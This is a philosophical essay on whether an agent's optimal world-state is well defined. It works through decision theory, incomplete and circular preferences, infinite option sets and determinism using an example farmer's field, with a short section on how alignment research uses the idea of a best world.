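# Is the best world-state for an agent well defined?

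## What does it mean for a world-state to be optimal for an agent?

In decision theory and economics, an option is optimal for an agent when it is at least as good, by that agent's own standard, as everything else the agent could choose. The agent may be a person, a firm, or anything else that has values and acts on them. The options are usually things like meals, investments, or routes to work. Philosophers also ask which whole world is best by a person's own standard, out of all the ways she could make things go.

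In easy cases, an agent's values and the worlds she could bring about are probably enough to determine which world is best for her. But people choose with incomplete knowledge, chance can affect the results of their choices, and their values may change. Each of these makes it less clear that "the best world for her" refers to one definite thing, so it helps to define the notion exactly before considering them.

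A world $x^*$ is optimal for an agent if it belongs to $A$, the set of worlds she can bring about, and $x^* \succeq y$ for every $y$ in $A$. Here $x \succeq y$ means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$ in her ranking, which orders worlds as better, worse or equally good. The ranking is complete if it compares every pair of worlds.

"Optimal for an agent" means optimal by the agent's ranking, which is not always what makes the agent's own life go well. The agent need not be selfish, so a mother who ranks her child's health above her own comfort may be quite uncomfortable in her optimal world-state.

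A utility function is the usual way to write down a ranking of world-states. *Values*, a reference page on the theory of agents, describes it as a function that takes a full specification of the world's state and returns a real number for how good that state is. When each option leads to one known outcome, an ordering is enough to pick the best option, since scores of 10, 7 and 0 put the same option on top as scores of 100, 2 and 1. Under uncertainty, the agent needs more than an ordering. In the page's example, an agent can go left, which changes nothing, or right, which leads to something good or something bad. The agent ranks good above neutral and neutral above bad, but whether going right is worth the risk depends on how likely the good and bad outcomes are and how far apart the outcomes are in value.

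### States and histories

A world-state is how everything is at one time, including every field, bank balance and memory. A world-history is everything that happens from beginning to end. People care about both. For example, whether someone kept a promise depends on what they promised earlier as well as on how things are now.

Suppose Ada promises to water her neighbour's tomatoes while he is away. In one history she waters them every evening. In another she doesn't bother, but it happens to rain each night and the plants stay just as healthy. He thanks her either way, and by the following spring the two worlds look much the same, including the friendship. But if Ada cares about keeping her word as well as about the tomatoes, she prefers the history in which she watered them, and a ranking based only on how the gardens look in spring would leave out that preference.

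The two end states are much the same but not identical, since Ada remembers what she did. In a deterministic world, as usually defined, the laws and one complete world-state fix the whole history, including the past, so two different histories cannot share a complete state. One could therefore rank complete end states and still account for the promise, by ranking lower every state that contains the faint traces of a summer without watering. This gives the right ranking but misrepresents Ada's reasons. She doesn't mind the traces themselves, and she would think no better of breaking her word if they were fainter.

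The best state also depends on the date. The best state for a field may be bare ploughed earth next month and a grown orchard in ten years. A ranking of states alone doesn't specify which date counts. Ranking whole histories avoids both problems, and "the optimal world-state" is then shorthand for the state, at a given time, in the best history the agent can bring about.

### When is the optimum well defined?

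The phrase "the optimal world for Ada" is well defined if an optimal world exists, if any other optimal world is exactly as good for her, and if the facts determine which worlds are optimal without a further evaluative choice.

Existence can fail, because some sets have no best member, just as there is no largest number. Ties do no harm: if two worlds are equally good and better than all the rest, both are optimal and Ada loses nothing by tossing a coin. (Two worlds that her ranking cannot compare are another matter. Each may be maximal, meaning that no available option is better, without either being optimal.)

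Although a ranking is an evaluation, the facts about Ada can settle how she ranks worlds, because her preferences are among those facts. Someone who hates orchards can still accurately report that she prefers them to ponds. A further evaluative choice is needed when the facts about Ada leave the ranking open. Suppose she preferred ponds at twenty and will prefer pasture at seventy. Someone then has to decide whether her past, present or future preferences count. If the answer depends on that decision, the phrase does not yet pick out a world, however much one knows about her.

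Calling something "ideal" can also leave a choice of this kind unstated. *Ideal agent*, a page by the agent-theory group Dovetail, considers processes that move the world up a preference ordering. It lists several candidates for the ideal process: one that ends at the top, one that starts at the bottom and ends at the top, one that makes this climb in the shortest time, and one that outdoes every other process in some class. These standards differ, because a world that starts near the top can end there without climbing from the bottom. Only the first resembles optimality as defined above, and only if "the top" means the top of the available states.

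People also say that there is no best world when they mean something weaker, but sometimes there really is none. Dovetail suggests that, similarly, there may be no best agent among those a computer could run, all of which fall short of the uncomputable ideal, just as there is no greatest rational number less than pi.

More often an optimum exists but nobody knows what it is, as in chess. *Unbounded analysis* recounts that Claude Shannon showed in 1950 how to play perfect chess by searching the tree of all legal moves. The tree is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The procedure labels every final position as a win, draw or loss, then works backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. This needs far more computing power than any real machine could supply, but every position before the end of the game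 has at least one best move, and would have one even if nobody had ever thought of the procedure.

An agent may also know what would be best but be unable to reach it. A player who has lost her queen may see exactly where a queen would give mate, and Ada might want a forty-year-old orchard by Friday. Such worlds rank high but lie outside $A$, so they are not candidates for the optimum. An agent can want them and still have a definite best world among those within reach.

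### Ada's field

Ada owns a field that she can make into an orchard, a pasture or a pond. The soil is sound, which makes the orchard worth 10 to her, the pasture 7 and the pond 0. Her world is deterministic, so each choice leads to exactly one history. She has full information, meaning she knows every fact that bears on the choice, including the condition of the soil and what it would be like to live beside each of the three. Her values don't change.

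The orchard (10) is at least as good as the pasture (7) and the pond (0), so it is optimal. It is also the only optimum, because neither alternative scores 10. This conclusion relies only on Ada's own value judgements, and she knows that the orchard is optimal.

It took a good many assumptions to make this so easy:

- The options are few and separate. There is no endless run of slightly better orchards.
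- Ada really has three options, even though the laws and the past already fix which one she will take.
- Each option leads to one history and not to a spread of possible ones.
- Her ranking compares every pair and never runs in a circle.
- She knows how each option would turn out.
- Her wishes already reflect that knowledge, so an ideal advisor (a fully informed, clear-thinking version of Ada) would not want something else for her.
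- Her values do not change with the years, and planting trees does not itself change them.

A less obvious assumption is that Ada's ranking covers complete worlds. As *Values* points out, an agent's values have to be stated in terms of its model of the world, which is much simpler than the world and probably loses information. Ada's model may include an orchard but not the position of every leaf. If her model is wrong, it is unclear what value the actual world has by her standard. If she learns more, some of her old values may stop making sense, which researchers call an ontological crisis. She might value "healthy soil" and then discover that the phrase covered several properties that don't always occur together. People also care about their own inner states, such as pain, so the worlds Ada ranks have to include her as well as the field. The basic case sets these problems aside by assuming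 that her model already matches the world.

### Best worlds in alignment theory

Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, uses the idea of an optimal world-state in an especially pure form. A standard reference point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) summarises it as an agent that takes all trajectories, ranks them by its utility function and carries out the best. The essay objects that this presupposes a "utility oracle", a built-in function that gives a consistent value to any world-state, and that such a function is incredibly difficult or impossible to build for sufficiently complex goals. The summary is a little loose, because in AIXI as Dovetail describes it, the agent maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observations, which is not the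 same as ranking world-states. The objection is still fair, but it concerns engineering, since a ranking can exist and have a top even if nobody can write it into a machine.

Theorists keep such idealisations because they make problems easier. *Infinite data/compute arguments in alignment* describes the method as relaxation, in which theorists drop the limits on data and computing power, solve the resulting problem, and use the solution as a guide to the original one. Any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the relaxed one can't be harder. If nobody can say what an AI with unlimited computing power ought to aim at, the difficulty must come from something other than limited computing power.

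Jessica Taylor's *A case for AI alignment being difficult* uses the best possible world according to a utility function $U$, written $w_U$, to measure how well $U$ is aligned with human values $V$. The measure is $V(w_U)$, the desirability of that world according to human values.

Suppose Ada hands her field to a manager who cares only about ducks. His best world is the pond, which scores 0 by Ada's values. A manager who ranks the orchard first, the pond second and the pasture last scores the full 10, even though he would choose the pond over the pasture in a year when no saplings were for sale. This is because the measure depends only on the top of the ranking. Now take a manager who just wants the field free of cattle. The orchard and the pond tie for first in his ranking, so either would suit him, but they are worth 10 and 0 to Ada, and the measure gives no single number.

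Other definitions of alignment don't refer to a best world-state. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. If the AI buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, but she actually prefers oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned, because the definition concerns its motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise, and finds "what the operator wants" even more troublesome than "trying".

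Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, pressed Christiano for something more formal. He asked whether one could score an AI by the share of the greatest physically feasible value that it would achieve with infinite computing power. Christiano thought not, partly because things unrelated to alignment, such as an accident in a physics experiment, also affect how much value anyone achieves. He tentatively proposed calling a system asymptotically aligned if it makes optimal decisions according to the operator's preferences when it has infinite computing power and perfect information about the operator. But he used "preferences" as a placeholder for a concept still to be defined, which would include the operator's enlightened preferences, beliefs and decision theory. His definition therefore reintroduces an optimum without specifying the ranking behind it.

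A more recent objection concerns whose ranking it is. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that to ask whether a system is aligned, we have to say for whom, to what degree and by what standard. The paper uses the economic model of a principal who delegates a task to an agent. In this model, misalignment can arise because the objective is wrong, because one side lacks information the other has, or because several principals want different things. Even a perfectly specified objective may not be enough if the people relying on the system cannot check what it does.

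This objection seems right about the bare word "aligned". It also applies to "human values" in Taylor's measure, at least where people's values diverge. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* grants that some do, since a person's drive to eat is about that person's own stomach. Similarly, Ada ranks the orchard first, but her neighbour downhill, whose cellar floods every spring, may rank the pond first. These rankings don't contradict each other, because each is relative to one person. The difficulty arises when someone asks for the best use of the field without saying for whom.

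## Is there always a best world-state under determinism and full information?

Even under determinism and full information, an agent may have no best history to bring about, because of how she ranks the available histories or how many there are.

A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options always has a best element. A ranking is transitive if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$ together imply $x \succeq z$. Ada can find her best option by going through the list in any order and keeping the best one so far. She starts with the pond, swaps it for the pasture, then swaps the pasture for the orchard. She can always make the next comparison because her ranking is complete, and she never has to return to an option she has rejected because it is transitive. For example, she doesn't need to compare the orchard with the pond, since the orchard is better than the pasture and the pasture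 is better than the pond. The option she has at the end of the list is at least as good as every other.

When there are infinitely many options, there may be no best one. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, gives two examples in which more money is always better. In the first, a person may take any whole number of dollars, so they could always have taken a dollar more. In the second, they may take any amount below \$100, and a larger amount is still always available. For example, someone who takes \$99.99 could have taken \$99.995.

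Neither set is compact. A set is compact if every infinite sequence of options in it has a subsequence that closes in on some option in the set. Roughly, this means that the options are bounded and the set includes its edges. Adding the option of exactly \$100 to the second set makes it compact and gives it a best option. The meaning of "closing in" is obvious for sums of money, but for whole world-histories someone has to define it, for example by the size of the region of space and time in which they differ.

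Compactness alone does not guarantee a best option. Suppose Ada can dig a pond to any depth from zero to two metres. Deeper is better, except that at exactly two metres she breaks through the clay and the water drains away. The set of depths is compact, but no depth is best, because every depth short of two metres is worse than a slightly greater one, and two metres gives her an empty hole. Upper semicontinuity rules this out by allowing value to jump up at a limit but not down. It requires that if a sequence of options converges to a limit, and every option in the sequence is at least as good as some option $x$, then the limit is at least as good as $x$ too.

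A complete, transitive and upper semicontinuous ranking of a non-empty compact set always has a best element. The proof is easiest to sketch for a ranking with scores. There is a sequence of options whose scores rise towards the highest level that any option reaches or approaches. By compactness, some of these options converge to an option in the set. By upper semicontinuity, that option scores at least as high as this level, so no option is better. The result also holds without scores. Kowalczyk argues that a related principle, transfinite transitivity, can replace upper semicontinuity in compact sets. It requires that if each option in a sequence is at least as good as the one before, the limit is at least as good as the first.

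These conditions are sufficient for a best option to exist, but not necessary. For example, if someone can take any amount above \$0, up to and including \$100, the best option is \$100, even though the set excludes its lower bound, \$0.

### Rankings that run in a circle

Suppose Ada prefers the orchard to the pasture, the pasture to the pond, and the pond to the orchard. Her preferences are complete and she has only three options, but none of them is optimal, or even maximal, because for each one there is another she prefers.

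Preferences like this can look quite reasonable even in someone who knows all the facts. *Vague Projects* discusses a well-known puzzle about the self-torturer, a poor woman attached to a device that causes pain. Each time she turns it up one setting she receives \$100,000, and the extra pain is too slight to notice, so each turn seems worth it. Eventually she is in unbearable pain and would gladly return all the money, and pay more besides, to be back where she started. She therefore prefers each setting to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last. She could know all this in advance, including how every setting feels.

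One response is that a circular ranking must contain a mistake. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* describes a simple picture of practical rationality, in which a rational agent tries to judge accurately which states of affairs are better, all things considered. On that picture, a circular ranking is a sign of error, provided that betterness itself can't be circular. Kowalczyk mentions an argument by John Broome that it can't be, because all comparatives, including "taller than", are transitive by virtue of their meaning. The self-torturer probably misjudges the small steps. They add up to agony, so at least some of them must harm her more than she thinks, even though she can't feel the difference.

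Circular preferences also expose people to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together lose money. If Ada owns the orchard, she will pay a little to swap it for the pond, again to swap the pond for the pasture, and again to get the orchard back.

These arguments give Ada a reason to change her ranking, but they don't determine which preference she should reverse. If she reverses her preference for the pond over the orchard, the orchard comes top. Reversing her preference for the pasture over the pond puts the pond top, and reversing her preference for the orchard over the pasture puts the pasture top. Ada has full information, so she can't settle the matter by finding a preference that rests on a factual error. Her circle is also stable, and doesn't come from choosing at random on different days. She has to make a further evaluative choice, and until she makes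 it, no use of the field is best for her.

Restricting her options has the same drawback. Without the pond she would choose the orchard, without the orchard the pasture, and without the pasture the pond. Removing an option settles the choice only if there is an independent reason to remove that one, such as a planning rule against ponds. The self-torturer might do better to settle for a setting that is good enough, and stop while she is rich and only slightly uncomfortable. That seems like good advice, although she would still rank the next setting higher.

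### Options that an agent cannot compare

A ranking can also have gaps, where neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good. In an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. The same argument works for preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces that version to the 1950s.

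Suppose Ada stops giving each use of the field a single score. She judges each use by the food it yields and the wildlife it shelters, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other. She counts one use as at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on both.

| Use of the field | Food | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 8 | 3 |
| Pasture | 6 | 6 |
| Pond | 1 | 9 |

No use is at least as good as both of the others, so none is optimal. All three are still maximal, because none is worse than another. Better saplings might raise the orchard's food score to 9, which would improve the orchard without making it better than the pond, as in Raz's example. If overgrazing cut the pasture's wildlife score to 2, the orchard would score higher than the pasture on both measures, and only the orchard and the pond would be maximal.

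Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses this distinction to separate two standards of choice. Optimising means choosing an optimal option, while maximising only means choosing a maximal one. Sen cares about the difference partly because people often have to choose before they have finished judging. Ada has to do something with her field, and letting thistles take it over would also be a choice. The two standards agree when the ranking is complete. When it has gaps, an option can be maximal without being optimal, but a finite set of options still has a maximal member as long as the ranking doesn't run in a circle.

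Sen also points out that preferences can depend on how a choice comes about and who makes it. Ada might enjoy the last slice of cake only if someone else offers it to her. A ranking of whole histories can account for this, because the offer is part of the history.

Philosophers disagree about what the gap between the two careers is. Some think that one career is better, or that they are exactly equal, and people just don't know which, so full information would close the gap. This is hard to believe in Ada's case, because she could know everything about orchards and ponds and still have no exchange rate between food and wildlife. Others, including Broome, think the gap is vagueness. On this view, one career is better or they are equal, but it is indeterminate which, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Broome's main argument relies on a principle about comparatives, and the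 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have found many counterexamples to it.

Chang thinks the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity, then imagines a series of sculptors, starting from Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. A small difference of a single kind shouldn't make a comparable pair incomparable, so he is also comparable with each earlier sculptor, including Michelangelo. Boot rejects Chang's case for parity and agrees with Raz that the small-improvement argument supports incomparability.

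Who is right about this matters little to whether an optimum exists. If the top options are on a par or incomparable, none of them is at least as good as all the others. If the comparison is vague, it is indeterminate which of them is. Either way, the facts don't determine a best world. Some philosophers of language argue that no comparative has gaps, so one of any two things must be at least as good, tall or creative as the other. Even if that is true of "better", Ada's preferences, on which the optimum depends, may still be incomplete.

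Ada could complete her ranking by adopting an exchange rate. If a point of wildlife is worth half a point of food, the orchard wins with 9.5. If it is worth one point, the pasture wins with 12, and if it is worth two, the pond wins with 19. All three rates are consistent with every preference she already had, so her existing values don't determine which to adopt. She could also leave the gaps and take any maximal option. Raz thinks this is justified, since Ada has good reasons for each. Chang adds that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so create a new reason to stick with it.

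### Does rationality require a complete ranking?

If rationality required people to fill the gaps in their preferences, accepting any maximal option would be a poor substitute for a complete ranking. The case for this requirement comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity. The other two, continuity and independence, concern options whose outcomes depend on chance, so they don't apply in Ada's deterministic world.

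The theorem doesn't show that a rational agent has to satisfy the conditions, so defenders of the theory add money-pump arguments. Suppose Ada owns the orchard, and someone offers her the pond in exchange. She prefers neither, so she may accept. Next he offers her a worse orchard, with a food score of 7, in exchange for the pond. She again prefers neither, so she may accept. Her preferences permitted each trade, but she now has a worse orchard than the one she started with.

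In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) regard Johan Gustafsson's version of this argument as the most extensive. Gustafsson first uses a money pump to defend completeness, then relies on completeness to defend the other three conditions, so his case for all four depends on that first argument.

Drawing on a reply by Thornley, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the first step fails. Ada can protect herself by refusing any offer that is worse than something she has already turned down. Having given up the good orchard, she declines the shabby one and keeps the pond. Petersen has since turned this into a formal rule of choice under which agents with incomplete preferences can't be money-pumped. Many decision theorists accept a weaker requirement than completeness, which is that a person's preferences can be extended into a complete and coherent ranking. Ada's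 preferences meet it, since any of the three exchange rates would give her such a ranking.

The central question is whether options that Ada has already given up should affect what she does next. Gustafsson accepts decision-tree separability, which is roughly the principle that only the options still ahead of her matter. If so, once she has the pond, it doesn't matter that she used to own a better orchard. Thornley takes no position on what rationality requires, because he is asking whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and treat Thornley's reply as a reason to doubt separability.

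They seem to be right, at least when the options are whole histories. If Ada gets nothing out of the trading itself, the history in which she ends up with the shabby orchard is worse than the history in which she keeps the good one, so it is not maximal. A fully informed Ada could see this before the first trade. Broome, however, thinks that someone who changes her mind and disowns her earlier choice need not be irrational, even if she ends up worse off. It would be puzzling, though, if she endorsed both choices at once.

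*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also contains objections that don't depend on money pumps. One is that many utility functions are too hard to compute with, so even a very capable agent could maximise them only approximately. Another is that expected utility theory predicts little by itself, since even an agent that does nothing counts as maximising some utility function. These are problems for using the theory to predict what agents will do, but they don't bear on whether an optimum exists, just as a chess position can have a best move that nobody can compute.

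The paper's account of where preferences come from is more relevant here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in stages. People evaluate their options by several separate standards, weigh those standards against each other where they can, and then act on the resulting preferences, which may be incomplete. One example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments indicating that people do have incomplete preferences. They want AI systems to respect these gaps, because a system with a complete ranking might steer people towards certain careers or social arrangements before they have formed any preference.

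Even if Gustafsson is right, the money pump only shows that Ada should have some exchange rate between food and wildlife, and she would still have to choose the rate.

### Improvement without end

An agent can have a complete and transitive ranking and still have no best option. John Pollock's classic 1983 example, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), is a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Its owner has no best time to drink it, because the wine would always be better later.

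If the owner is immortal, waiting another day is always better, but if he always waits, he never drinks the wine. Sen's weaker standard doesn't help, because every date is worse than the next and so no date is maximal. As the dates get later, they converge to never drinking at all. Adding "never" would make the set of options compact, but the value would drop suddenly at that point, as it did when Ada's pond drained.

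There can be no best world-state even when rewards are bounded. In *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, a being called Omega invites an immortal to name any real number $r$ greater than zero, and pays $1 - r$ units of utility, plus compensation for the time and effort of naming it. The payment is always less than 1, but whatever $r$ the immortal names, $r/2$ would have been better.

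Choosing step by step can make things worse. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she has to leave the Garden, which she wants above all to avoid. A single piece never makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so whatever else she takes, she does better to take that piece too. If she applies this reasoning to every piece, she loses the Garden. She can avoid this by irrevocably committing herself, if she is able to, to taking only the first million pieces, say, although two million would have been better. If she can't commit herself, and is sure that each choice has no influence on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she can be perfectly rational at every step and still lose the Garden.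 The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2019) describes it as a common theme that plausible rules, including always taking the dominant option, lead to problems when there are infinitely many options or decisions.

Infinite worlds cause a related problem for an agent who cares about everyone. If infinitely many people each have welfare 1 in one world and 2 in another, both totals are infinite, so the totals don't show that the second world is better. The second world is better according to strong Pareto, the principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. But strong Pareto doesn't rank two worlds if some people are better off in one and others are better off in the other. A natural addition would be that rearranging who has which level of welfare leaves a world exactly as good.

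With infinitely many people, these two principles conflict. Suppose there is one person for each integer, and everyone from person 1 upwards has welfare 1 while the rest have 0. Raising person 0 to 1 is better for person 0 and worse for nobody, but it also only shifts the original pattern by one place.

Kowalczyk shows that the problem remains even if only finitely many people may swap welfare levels. In one example, infinitely many people stand in a line, and there is one dose of a potion that would give the first person 2 units of welfare, the second 4, the third 8, and so on. It is better for the second person to drink it than the first, because if the second drinks it, swapping their levels would leave the first with 4 instead of 2 and nobody worse off. Likewise, it is always better for the next person in line to drink it, just as EverBetter Wine is always better if drunk later. But if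 everyone passes the potion on, nobody drinks it, which is worse than if the first person had.

It would be odd to change the agent's ranking in the wine case, since there is nothing wrong with preferring better wine. In the potion case, the agent could give up one of the principles, for example by caring more about people near the front of the line, but she would then be changing her values to avoid the problem.

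She could also settle for something good enough, and some philosophers regard contentment with a moderate amount as a virtue. How well this works depends on the case. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If each extra year adds less and less, so that the value of a life approaches a ceiling, a very large number of years gets close to it. If every year adds the same value, there is no ceiling to get close to. They think one can then only rank the choices, with two years better than one, and that there is no single answer to what the person should do. A threshold for "good enough" would give an answer, but it would be arbitrary.

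The remaining reply is to restrict the options. Arntzenius and colleagues call a ban on infinite sets of options a "craven line of retreat", because it looks ad hoc. It probably is ad hoc as a rule for decision theory, but a particular agent's options may in fact be limited. Ada won't live forever, so there is a last day on which she can open the bottle. With full information she knows which day that is, and it is the best day to drink the wine if she cares only about its quality.

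## Can an agent inside a deterministic world know everything and still have options?

In the basic case, Ada has three options and full information about a deterministic world. These assumptions are in tension because the past and the laws of such a world allow only one future, and someone who knew everything would know which one.

Suppose the past and the laws of nature determine that Ada will dig the pond. If she can only bring about histories that fit both, her set of options $A$ has only one member. Digging the pond is then optimal because she has no alternative, and by the same reasoning everyone always does the best they can. For "the best available world" to mean more than "the actual world", some histories that won't happen have to count as available.

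### What makes something an option

David Lewis's approach uses counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Ada's options are the histories that would have come about if she had chosen differently. To find out what would have happened if she had planted the orchard, Lewis considers the possible worlds in which she plants it and picks those most similar to the actual world. These match the actual world until shortly before her choice. Then a "small miracle" occurs, such as a neuron firing when in fact it didn't, and everything afterwards follows the actual laws. This gives Ada three histories to compare.

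It also seems to give her the power to break the laws of nature. Lewis denied this in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" On his view, if Ada had planted the orchard, some event would have broken a law, but not her planting or anything it caused. Peter van Inwagen objected that Ada would still need the ability to perform miracles. Helen Beebee, in "Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited", rejects that objection but thinks that Lewis can't rule out such an ability, given his view that laws are just the regularities that best combine simplicity and strength. She would fix this with a broadly conditional account of abilities, on which, roughly, Ada can do whatever she would do if she chose to do it. This dispute matters more for free will than for the optimum, since we can compare the three histories without deciding whether Ada is responsible for the pond.

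Isaac Levi started from the agent's point of view, where an option is something she can treat as open while she deliberates. His slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak version, that a deliberating agent gives none of her options a probability of zero or one, from a strong version, that she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that even the weak version, as Rabinowicz worded it, was too strong. Alan Hájek rejects the slogan altogether in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) and argues that probabilities for one's own options could have many uses. The strong version seems hard to believe, because someone who nearly always orders the same curry can be 95% sure that she will order it tonight and still deliberate over the menu.

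But even the weak version conflicts with knowing everything. If Ada is certain that she will dig the pond, she gives the orchard and the pasture probability zero and has nothing left to decide. On a view like this, her full information has to leave out what she will choose. Besides knowing which options are open, she also has to know what would follow from each.

Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, treats free choice as a product of deterministic mechanisms. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he describes people as machines that make choices, and argues that making choices requires no exception to determinism. A chess program, for example, works out where each legal move leads and plays the one with the best score. The position and the code determine the move in advance, but they do so through this comparison. A rejected move was still an option in the sense that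 the program would have played it if it had had the best score.

This seems to be the right account of choosing. But the chess program has an advantage over Ada, because the rules of chess specify what follows from every legal move, including moves the program will never make. Ada has to work out what would follow from a choice that the past and the laws rule out.

### Bets on the past and on the laws

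*Decision-making under determinism* points out that Ada can't hold both the distant past and the laws fixed when she compares her options, because together they settle what she will do. Yet it seems that she should, since she controls neither. McNamara writes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, a different choice would mean either a violation of the laws or a different distant past. Lewis keeps the past and lets a law fail. *Fixing the Past and the Laws* discusses Cian Dorr's view that the past would have been different.

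For most choices, it doesn't matter who is right. Ada doesn't care where a few particles were ten million years ago, so the orchard is best either way. Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a case where it does matter. Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition $P$, which is roughly the claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will now take Bet 2.

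| | $P$ is true | $P$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins \$10 | loses \$1 |
| Bet 2 | wins \$1 | loses \$10 |

Suppose Suzie takes Bet 2. Then $P$ is true, and she wins \$1. By Lewis's method, if she had taken Bet 1 the distant past would have been the same, so $P$ would still have been true and she would have won \$10. Bet 1 was therefore optimal. By Dorr's method, if she had taken Bet 1 the past would have been different, so $P$ would have been false and she would have lost \$1. Bet 2 was therefore optimal. Both calculations use the same actual facts and the same ranking, which puts more money above less, and they differ only in what would have happened if Suzie had taken Bet 1.

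Ahmed argues against causal decision theory, on which agents should choose by what their acts would bring about. Given Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the theory implies that Suzie should take Bet 1, because it pays \$9 more than Bet 2 whether or not $P$ is true. But in a deterministic world, everyone who takes Bet 1 loses a dollar and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins one. Bet 1 could pay out only if a law of nature failed, so Ahmed regards it as a bet against the laws. He reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2.

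In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) uses two cases that have the same probabilities to show a drawback for causal decision theorists of adopting Dorr's counterfactuals. Let $D$ be a deterministic theory that the agent thinks is more likely true than false. Let $H$ be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with $D$, entails that she now raises her hand.

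In "Betting on the laws", she affirms $D$ by raising her hand and denies it by not raising it, and she cares only about being right. She should obviously raise it. In "Newcomb on the past", she greatly prefers that $H$ be true and slightly prefers not to raise her hand. She can't affect what happened in 1900, so causal decision theorists are under pressure to say that she shouldn't raise it, however much she cares about $H$.

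Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it values each option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. Write $P_R$ for the probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and $P_N$ for those on the supposition that she doesn't. To favour raising it in "Betting on the laws", a theory needs $P_R(D) > P_N(\text{not-}D)$. To favour not raising it in "Newcomb on the past", however much $H$ is worth, it needs $P_N(H) \ge P_R(H)$. But if she raises her hand and $D$ is true, $H$ must be true, so $P_R(H) \ge P_R(D)$. If she doesn't raise it and $H$ is true, $D$ must be false, so $P_N(\text{not-}D) \ge P_N(H)$. Together these give

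$$P_N(\text{not-}D) \ge P_N(H) \ge P_R(H) \ge P_R(D),$$

which contradicts what "Betting on the laws" requires.

Lewis's counterfactuals wrongly imply that the laws of nature would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise, and Dorr's imply that she should raise her hand to make 1900 turn out well. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* attributes both problems to the standard counterfactuals, not to causal decision theory itself. One of its repairs avoids the first problem by adding impossible worlds to Lewis's account.

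Dorr's method looks better for defining an optimum, since Lewis's method includes a \$10 win for Suzie that nobody in a law-abiding world could collect. The odd result about 1900 arises only for someone with very unusual concerns, which Elga mentions as a reason to tolerate it. Still, for an agent who bets on the distant past or the laws, the best available world depends on how one evaluates counterfactuals, and philosophers have not agreed on a method.

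### A device that does the opposite

If Ada knew everything about her world, she could presumably predict all of it. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) argues that nothing inside a deterministic world can predict all of that world, however much it knows and however fast it calculates.

They imagine a predictor and a device. At a set time, the predictor must write down 0 or 1 as its forecast of the device's output. The device then reads the forecast and outputs the other number. If $P$ now stands for the forecast and $A$ for the output, a correct forecast requires $P = A$. But the device makes $A = \text{not-}P$, so a correct forecast would have to satisfy $P = \text{not-}P$, and neither 0 nor 1 does. Calculating faster doesn't help, because the device responds only after the forecast is complete.

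*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box that flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when someone feeds it "red". Such a device is easy to build, since a short deterministic program could do the same.

The past and the laws still fix what happens. If the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution, it writes 0 here and the device outputs 1. An observer outside the world could calculate both events and correctly forecast 1, because the device never reads the observer's forecast. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The observer has three unknowns: the predictor's forecast, the device's output and the observer's own forecast. The laws fix the first two, and the observer sets the third equal to the output. The predictor has only the first two unknowns,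 which the laws already fix, so requiring them to be equal adds a condition that may not hold. It would always hold if the device copied the forecast instead of reversing it.

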